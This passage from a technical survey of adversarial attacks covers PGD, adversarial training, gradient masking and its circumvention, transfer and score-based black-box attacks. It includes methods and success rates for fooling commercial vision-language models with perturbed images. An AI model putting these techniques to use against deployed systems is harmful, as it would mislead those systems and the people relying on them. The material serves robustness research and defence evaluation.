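| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The attack that was strongest on digital images was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Each row covers only about 100 random images, so a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the order of the three attacks is the same at both budgets.

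Printing only images that the model misclassified with at least 80% confidence reduced FGSM's destruction rate at 16 levels to 5.1% but raised the basic iterative method's rate to 60.0%. The iterative attack's confident errors apparently depended on exact pixel values.

Kurakin and colleagues took their photographs nearly head-on, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that they did not test rotation, skew or zoom. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and found that printing destroyed the perturbations of ordinary gradient attacks. When the attacks instead computed the loss on the photographed image and ignored the effect of the printer and camera when passing the gradient back, they worked again, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero. The survival of plain FGSM images in 2016 may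 therefore have depended on the particular set-up.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterative attack as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Each iteration takes a step along the gradient and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest permitted point. Because an attacker raises the loss, the method is, strictly speaking, gradient ascent. Their version starts at a random point in the norm ball instead of at the original image.

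```
repeat R times:                            (restarts)
    δ ← random point in the norm ball
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                (for L2: δ + α · g/‖g‖₂)
        δ ← project δ onto the norm ball
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x          (pixel range)
    if the model misclassifies x + δ, return x + δ
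return "nothing found"
```

The projection depends on the norm:

- For L∞, cut off each entry separately: δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε).
- For L2, shorten the whole perturbation if it is too long: δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

With a budget of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.25, 0.25) in L∞. In L2 its length is 0.5, so it shrinks by half to (0.15, 0.2). Clipping to the pixel range afterwards keeps the image in the norm ball, because it only moves values back towards the original.

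The random start helps when the slopes at the original image are misleading. In the earlier DeepFool example, the score is 1 − x₁ − x₂², and the slope along x₂ is zero at (0, 0). With an L∞ budget of 0.65, the basic iterative method never changes x₂ and stops at (0.65, 0), where the score is 0.35. Almost any random start has a nonzero slope along x₂, so PGD reaches (0.65, 0.65) or (0.65, −0.65), where the score is −0.07 and the label has changed.

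Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. Each restart requires another full run, so evaluators have to divide their computation between more restarts and more steps per run.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues used PGD mainly for defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. They asked for parameters that minimise the average *worst-case* loss:

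minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack problem, and the outer minimisation trains a robust model. If the worst-case loss for an image is small, no attack within the budget can fool the model on that image. This formulation gave attacks and defences a common goal, whereas earlier defences had mostly aimed to stop particular attacks.

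Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, PGD attacks the current network, which then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images alone. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut. It implies that, for a smooth loss, the parameter gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, so training can ignore how that perturbation changes with the parameters. The theorem does not strictly apply to these networks, because ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

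For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a PGD attack with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. The table gives its accuracy under white-box attacks at that budget.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
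| PGD with the logit-margin loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |

The same network trained on clean images had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM alone. For CIFAR-10, training used 7 steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A wide residual network trained this way reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues called this result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

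MNIST is probably a special case, because a network can resist attacks on it by thresholding pixels, which doesn't work for natural photographs. The first layer of the robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters act as thresholds, so a pixel well below the threshold has no effect, even after a change of 0.3. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that converting the digits to pure black and white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

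Robust training also needs larger networks. Small networks trained on MNIST against PGD learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn the digits well from clean images. Robust training takes more computation too, because with 7 attack steps, each batch needs about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which first applied PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 parallel workers.

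### What "universal first-order adversary" means

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If this is right, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack.

The main evidence in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" came from restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, running until the loss stopped rising. The runs reached many separate local maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the norm ball, and the loss dipped along the line between them. Yet for each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. An attacker who finds one local maximum therefore seems to lose little by not finding the others.

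The experiment shows that more restarts of the same attack are unlikely to find a much higher loss on those images. It cannot rule out isolated maxima that gradient steps rarely reach, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Runs with similar losses can also produce different predicted labels, because a tiny difference in loss can change the label near the decision boundary. On MNIST, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 reduced the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

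The conjecture also doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested versions of both models with several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best gradient attack left an accuracy of 44.28%, and adding all the others only reduced it to 44.04%, so the conjecture has held up well there. On MNIST, the strongest attack was Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and left an accuracy of 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. The threshold filters may be part of the reason, since their slope is zero for pixels below the threshold.

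Silva and Najafirad (2020) stress in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training does not guarantee that an image has no adversarial examples nearby, because PGD can miss the true maximum. The min–max formula would provide that guarantee only if the inner maximization were solved exactly or bounded from above.

### When the softmax hides the slope

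A narrow range of losses can even be a sign of a failed attack. If the gradient is zero throughout the norm ball, all 100,000 runs stay where they started and end with nearly the same loss.

The following classifier behaves this way. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with logits

z_A = 3,000x₁ and z_B = 3,000x₂

The image is (0.52, 0.48), its true class is A, and the L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The logits are 1,560 and 1,440, a gap of 120, so the probability of B is e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². As with defensive distillation, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

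(p_A − 1) · (3,000, 0) + p_B · (0, 3,000) = (0, 0)

The sign of zero is zero, so the basic iterative method leaves the input unchanged. The logit margin z_B − z_A, however, has the gradient (−3,000, 3,000) at every point. An attacker who follows the sign of this gradient lowers x₁ and raises x₂, reaching about (0.489, 0.511). This adversarial example is within the budget, and its logit for B is 68 higher than its logit for A.

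Dividing both logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, but it reduces the gap between them to 1.2 and raises p_B to 0.23. The cross-entropy gradient is then about (−7, 7), and the attack works.

Rounding can also remove part of the gradient. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic the slope for the true class's logit rounds to zero once its lead exceeds about 16.6, while the slopes for the other logits stay nonzero up to a lead of about 88. If the weights in the example are 500 instead of 3,000, the lead is 20, and the gradient is zero for x₁ but not for x₂. FGSM then raises only x₂ and leaves A ahead by 4.3. An iterative attack with steps of 2/255 also moves only x₂ at first, but that step reduces the lead to 16.1. The gradient for x₁ is then nonzero, so later steps also lower x₁, and the label changes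 on the fourth step.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a strong iterative attack with cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% under one that compared logits.

### Why training on FGSM fails

PGD training takes a lot of compute, and researchers first tried training on single steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network this way, and it resisted single-step attacks. The next table shows how misleading such a result can be. It gives Mądry and colleagues' accuracies for the same wide CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training, with a budget of 8/255.

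| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had also seen this effect and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label, and the network can learn to use that information to classify the image.

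Tramèr and colleagues gave a more general explanation. A network trained on FGSM images can lower its loss equally well by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction.

In one dimension, suppose that the loss rises steadily from left to right, except within one brightness level of the image, where a small kink reverses the slope. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM measures the slope inside the kink and jumps 8 levels to the left, where the loss is low. A random start falls outside the kink seven times out of eight, and from most of those points PGD climbs to the right, where the loss is high.

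Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on the ImageNet network fit this account. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, a single-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, so its loss surface near the images was misleading rather than flat.

They also found that taking a random step of half the budget before computing the gradient got past the kink and took little computation. With a budget of 16/256, this raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one along the network's own gradient at the image. Training on this randomised attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained on it classified over 90% of images correctly under the same attack,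 but only 18.0% under PGD.

Single-step training can work if done carefully. *Fast is better than free* (2020) got good results by using a random start and a suitable step size, and by stopping training when accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped. The paper called this drop "catastrophic overfitting".

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the drop in detail. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the data, with most of the fall taking about 75 batches, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. Robustness fell by 69–77%, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so it gave almost no signal to return to the robust weights. A weak iterative attack with three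 steps of 2/255 also missed the collapse, and robust accuracy measured this way appeared to rise, to 86%.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, authors of new defences routinely tested them against iterative attacks, and many reported high robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that much of this robustness came from gradient masking. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence itself causes the masking, and described three kinds:

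- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence includes an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs many rounds of optimisation on the image before classifying it.

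Several symptoms suggest that a defence hides gradients. Attacks may not succeed more often when given more steps or a larger perturbation budget, and they may fall short of 100% success even with an unlimited budget. Attacks without access to the model may do better than white-box attacks, and random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues warn that this list may not cover every case.

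#### Three ways round them

Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. Many defences first clean the image with some function g and then classify g(x). Since g(x) is meant to look like x, the attacker can treat g as the identity on the backward pass and use the classifier's gradient at g(x) as the gradient at x.

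A defence might round a pixel of 0.52 to 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel still gives 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 0.5 to move the pixel over several steps until the rounded value changes. Because this gradient is only approximate, the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well worked much worse or not at all, presumably because the attacker was then fooling a different model.

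Against a defence that makes random choices, the attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to look for a perturbation that works on average over those choices. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* had introduced EOT for attacks in the physical world. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker runs the defence several times, say ten, and uses the mean gradient.

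When a defence runs a very long computation, the attacker can avoid passing gradients through it by changing variables. For example, a defence might replace each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. The attacker then writes the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and optimises z.

#### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the defenses in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof.

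| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial images by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
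| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on images made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

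The L∞ budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade training, where it was 0.015. The attacks on input transformations and Defense-GAN used the L2 norm.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality missed high-confidence adversarial images made without any knowledge of it, so no special attack was needed. It had not been proposed as a standalone defence.

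Thermometer encoding turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. The inventors' attack left 50% accuracy, but BPDA replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp and reduced accuracy to 0%. The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, which BPDA reduced to 30%, below the result for adversarial training alone. The original paper already contained a warning sign, because images transferred from another model reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% under the white-box attack.

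The inventors of random resizing had thought it computationally impossible to attack all the random patterns at once, and their strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

Defense-GAN was harder to break because its search for a replacement image is imprecise. It uses gradient descent to look for the generated image nearest to the input, but often returns a slightly different one. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect search would have returned these unchanged, but the actual search can alter them enough to undo the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

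One of the nine results was wrong as first published. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the 2018 reimplementation of that defence had left out averaging the output over many runs. Against the correct version, the original attack mostly failed, even with over 10,000 steps. But adversarial images made on the unpruned network fooled the defended one more often than the direct attack did, which is one of the listed symptoms. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the defence on the forward pass and used the unpruned network's gradient on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which supported the original conclusion that the defence could be broken.

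Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the two defences based on adversarial training. Cascade training had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, at a perturbation budget where PGD training keeps over 70%. PGD training showed no symptoms of hidden gradients, and attacks on it succeeded on about half the images, so its gradients were evidently useful to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every new defence against an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

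## From 2016: attacks carried over from another model

A transfer attack needs no gradients from the target model. The attacker runs a gradient attack on a surrogate model and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target also misclassifies it, the perturbation has transferred.

### First evidence

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial examples made for each of their six MNIST models to the other five. Examples made for the sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% on the network with two layers of 100. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one and a half times as large as the adversarial perturbations, caused no errors. Examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the larger one.

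Szegedy and colleagues also split the training images into two halves and trained networks with the same architecture on each. The networks still shared weaknesses. Examples made for one raised the other's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. When the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. As in Carlini and Wagner's tests on distilled networks, images that barely fool the surrogate often fail to fool the target, so transfer attacks usually set a fixed perturbation limit and use all of it.

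### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

An attacker may have no suitable surrogate and no large dataset to train one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate, which they called a substitute, using only labels from the target:

1. Collect a few relevant images, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the target to label them and train the substitute on its answers.
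3. For each image x, compute the slopes of the substitute's output for the assigned label, and add the new image x + λ · sign(slopes), where λ sets the step size.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute and repeat.

Each round doubles the training set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The new images are shifted from existing ones in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps it learn the target's decision boundary from few queries. Substitutes trained on images with random noise added learned almost nothing useful.

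Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on models that three online services had trained for them. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. For Amazon and Google, the substitute was only a logistic regression, a linear model. The attack also got past defences that hide the target's gradients, because it never uses those gradients.

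This method still needs many queries to train the substitute model. Some later attacks also query the target and use a substitute's gradient only as a starting point. The attacks below do not query the target.

### Why more steps can transfer worse

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet value. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets included other convolutional networks, five defended models, and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

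The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages, which inflates the scores of attacks that work mainly on the surrogate, so the last column leaves it out.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
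| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| DIM (random resizing and padding) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.6 |
| BFA (internal features) | 98.4 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| MEF (flat regions of the loss) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 94.3 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 85.8 |
| OPS (many transformations and random noise) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

The basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps, fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers less well than a single step. It overfits to the surrogate because each gradient reflects details of that model's loss surface at the current image, and the steps lead towards a maximum that other models may not share. Most remedies resemble those used when a model overfits its training data.

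### Remedies for overfitting

Momentum was one of the first. Dong and colleagues introduced MI-FGSM in 2018, which steps along a running total of past gradients:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁))

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss at the current image, m₀ is zero, and μ sets how much of the earlier total remains. Dividing by the L1 norm stops a few large gradients from dominating the total. With μ = 0, this is the basic iterative method.

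Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. The basic method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. A slope that keeps changing sign probably reflects local detail in the surrogate, and momentum averages out much of it.

Another remedy is to attack several surrogates at once by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone had a success rate of 14.5% on ViT and 28.1% on Swin, both transformers. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together, the rates rose to 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin.

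Input transformations provide some of the same benefit with a single surrogate. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation cannot depend on the exact alignment of the pixels with the surrogate's filters. Later methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, mix in other images, or learn which transformations to combine.

Some attacks replace cross-entropy with a loss on the network's internal features, because the middle layers of different networks often respond to similar patterns even when their final layers differ. FIA, for example, masks random parts of the image and averages the gradients with respect to a middle layer to find the features that consistently support the correct label. It then suppresses those features. BFA builds on FIA.

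MEF searches for an image whose neighbors also have a high loss, because a broad peak in the surrogate's loss is more likely than a narrow one to overlap with a peak in the target's. DRA instead retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images in each class.

### What the benchmark found

Input transformations often did better than changes to the gradient step, and OPS had the highest average of all. Wang and colleagues nevertheless warn against ranking whole families, since an attacker can combine methods from several. The untargeted attacks were all set to ten steps, but many compute several gradients per step, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

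They also found that many papers had compared new attacks with weak or unsuitable baselines. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using others from nearby images, averaged 52.7% with the surrogate included, while two later gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers on input transformations had compared their methods only with gradient-based attacks, which usually transfer less well. Others tested images with fractional brightness values, which ordinary image files cannot store.

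Success rates on defended models are also hard to interpret. The adversarially trained model misclassified about 40% of the images under each of FGSM, the basic iterative method and MI-FGSM. The benchmark's formula counts every misclassified image, so many of these may be images that the model would have misclassified without an attack.

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer, because the attacked model must predict one particular wrong class. With 300 steps, a simple ensemble attack produced the intended class less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. L2T, the best method in these tests, learns which transformations to combine at each step. It succeeded 41.5% of the time on ViT but almost always failed against the adversarially trained model.

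### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity. If networks trained on the same task learn similar, nearly linear functions, a step that raises the loss of one should raise the loss of the others. The gradients don't have to match closely. In the earlier linear example, an attacker with only 60% of the signs right still did far better than random noise, so a surrogate whose gradient signs matched the target's that often would be useful. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's, which supports the idea of shared directions but does not explain where they come from.

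*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests one reason attacks transfer between models. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must overlap them, so a small change can disturb several features at once. The paper proves that two networks share the same best attack directions if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation. In its experiments, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features similarly when all the features in the data were correlated, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. The rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated.

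In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that different networks may learn many of the same useful but easily reversed patterns from the data, and so fail on the same perturbations. This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks trained on separate images. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also supports this explanation, because the new network learned from perturbations made on another one.

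*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining in systems that detect faked images. Detectors may inherit fragile patterns from the same pretrained model, but the study did not measure their gradients or internal features, so it cannot confirm this. Shared patterns and aligned gradients are also compatible explanations, since networks that learn the same patterns would tend to have similar gradients.

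Results on adversarially trained networks suggest that fragile patterns don't fully explain transfer. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, yet *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations transfer especially well from one robust classifier to another, even across architectures. Plain PGD did about as well as OPS in that setting. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes the strong transfer between robust classifiers to their shared reliance on meaningful parts of the object.

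Researchers disagree on whether robust surrogates also help in attacks on non-robust networks. *Defense That Attacks* reports that robust surrogates consistently produce more transferable examples, while *RobustBlack* (2024) found that they make attacks on non-robust targets less effective.

### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and answers questions about it in text. Its owner usually keeps the parameters secret, but attackers can use open image encoders such as CLIP as surrogates. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The attacker perturbs one image until its embedding is similar to that of a second image, hoping that the vision-language model will describe the second image instead.

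Earlier attacks of this kind mostly failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that most of their attempts failed too unless they randomly cropped the image under attack. At each of 300 steps, their M-Attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the image, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture. It averages the loss over three CLIP encoders.

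Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that consecutive crops gave almost unrelated gradients, even when they largely overlapped. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, therefore averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. It also uses pictures similar to the target as guides. The table gives success rates on 100 image pairs at three L∞ budgets.

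| Attack | Commercial model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Norm-bounded adversarial images made using open models can mislead current commercial models, but the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is rarely enough, except against Grok. Success rates vary between tests. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report 60% against GPT-6 Astra in their main comparison and 53% on a larger set of 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same budget.

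These figures use a lenient definition of success. The commercial model describes both the altered image and the target picture, a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. Li and colleagues also checked the description of the altered image for keywords that people had assigned to the target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". At 16/255, 95% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded by the similarity score, but GPT-4o's description matched all the keywords in only 13% of cases.

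The number of surrogates also matters here. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that M-Attack with a single CLIP encoder succeeded in 65% of attempts against GPT-4o and 34% against GPT-5-mini. When Zhao and colleagues added two other kinds of surrogate to their CLIP encoders, the success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used an open vision-language model to decide where to concentrate the perturbation. Their attack, VISTA-Proxy, covers parts of the image and records how the open model's answers change. At 16/255, it succeeded in 93% of attempts against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack did about as well on the first two models, with 96% and 81%, but succeeded only 9% of the time on Claude. A version of VISTA that sent 121 queries per image to the target raised the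 rate on Claude to 70%.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack had a 9% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Zhao and colleagues measured 85% on the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the two groups used different target pictures and judges.

Results from different papers are as difficult to compare here as they are for image classifiers. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a targeted success rate of 26% on Claude 3.5 and only 7% for M-Attack, but M-Attack's own paper reported 29%. When Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack on six newer models, it succeeded on only 1% to 4% of attempts. However, they had to use a fallback setting because SGHA-Attack's developers had not released some of the images the attack needs.

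Reasoning about the image gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of attempts against OpenAI's o3, whose output sometimes mentioned suspicious marks but still described the target picture. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 75 lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only from 99% to 97%. Cleaning them with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, reduced the rate to 72% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 20% on Claude 3.7.

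## From 2017: attacks that use only the model's scores

A transfer attack can fail because the surrogate and the target respond to different changes. An attacker who can query the target and see its class scores can measure its response directly, so they don't need a surrogate. The first attacks of this kind on large networks needed hundreds of thousands of queries per image, but by 2020 a few hundred were often enough.

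### ZOO: one slope at a time

*ZOO* (zeroth-order optimisation; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack to this setting. It replaces the network's logits and gradients, which the original attack uses, with quantities an outsider can obtain.

In place of the logits, ZOO puts the logarithms of the returned probabilities into the logit-margin loss:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} ln pᵢ − ln p_t, −κ)

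Chen and colleagues used logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. The resulting loss equals the original one, because softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, so ln pᵢ − ln p_t is exactly zᵢ − z_t. The attacker can therefore compute the logit margin without seeing any logits, provided the service returns every probability with enough digits.

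In place of backpropagation, ZOO estimates each slope from two queries, one with entry i slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at entry i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. With the loss at the current image, the same two queries also give the curvature along that entry:

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)) / h²

ZOO picks entries at random and updates each one using the estimates for that entry. One version uses Newton's method, dividing the slope by the curvature, but follows the slope alone where the curvature is not positive. The other uses Adam with separate running averages for each entry. Adam was usually faster and found smaller perturbations.

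The value of h is about a fortieth of one brightness level. Saving both queries as ordinary image files would round them to the same picture, so ZOO with this setting works only on a target that accepts fractional pixel values.

### What ZOO costs

The Inception v3 network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 entries. At two queries per entry, a single full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Updating a few entries at a time lets the attack make progress sooner, but there are still too many entries to cover. Chen and colleagues reduced the cost in three ways:

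- **A smaller search space.** The attack optimises a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 unknowns.
- **Hierarchical refinement.** Some images have no adversarial example in such a coarse space. When progress stalls, the attack moves to a grid of 64 × 64 and later 128 × 128, starting from the perturbation found so far.
- **Importance sampling.** On the finer grids, the attack more often picks entries in regions where the perturbation is already large, which tend to lie near the main object.

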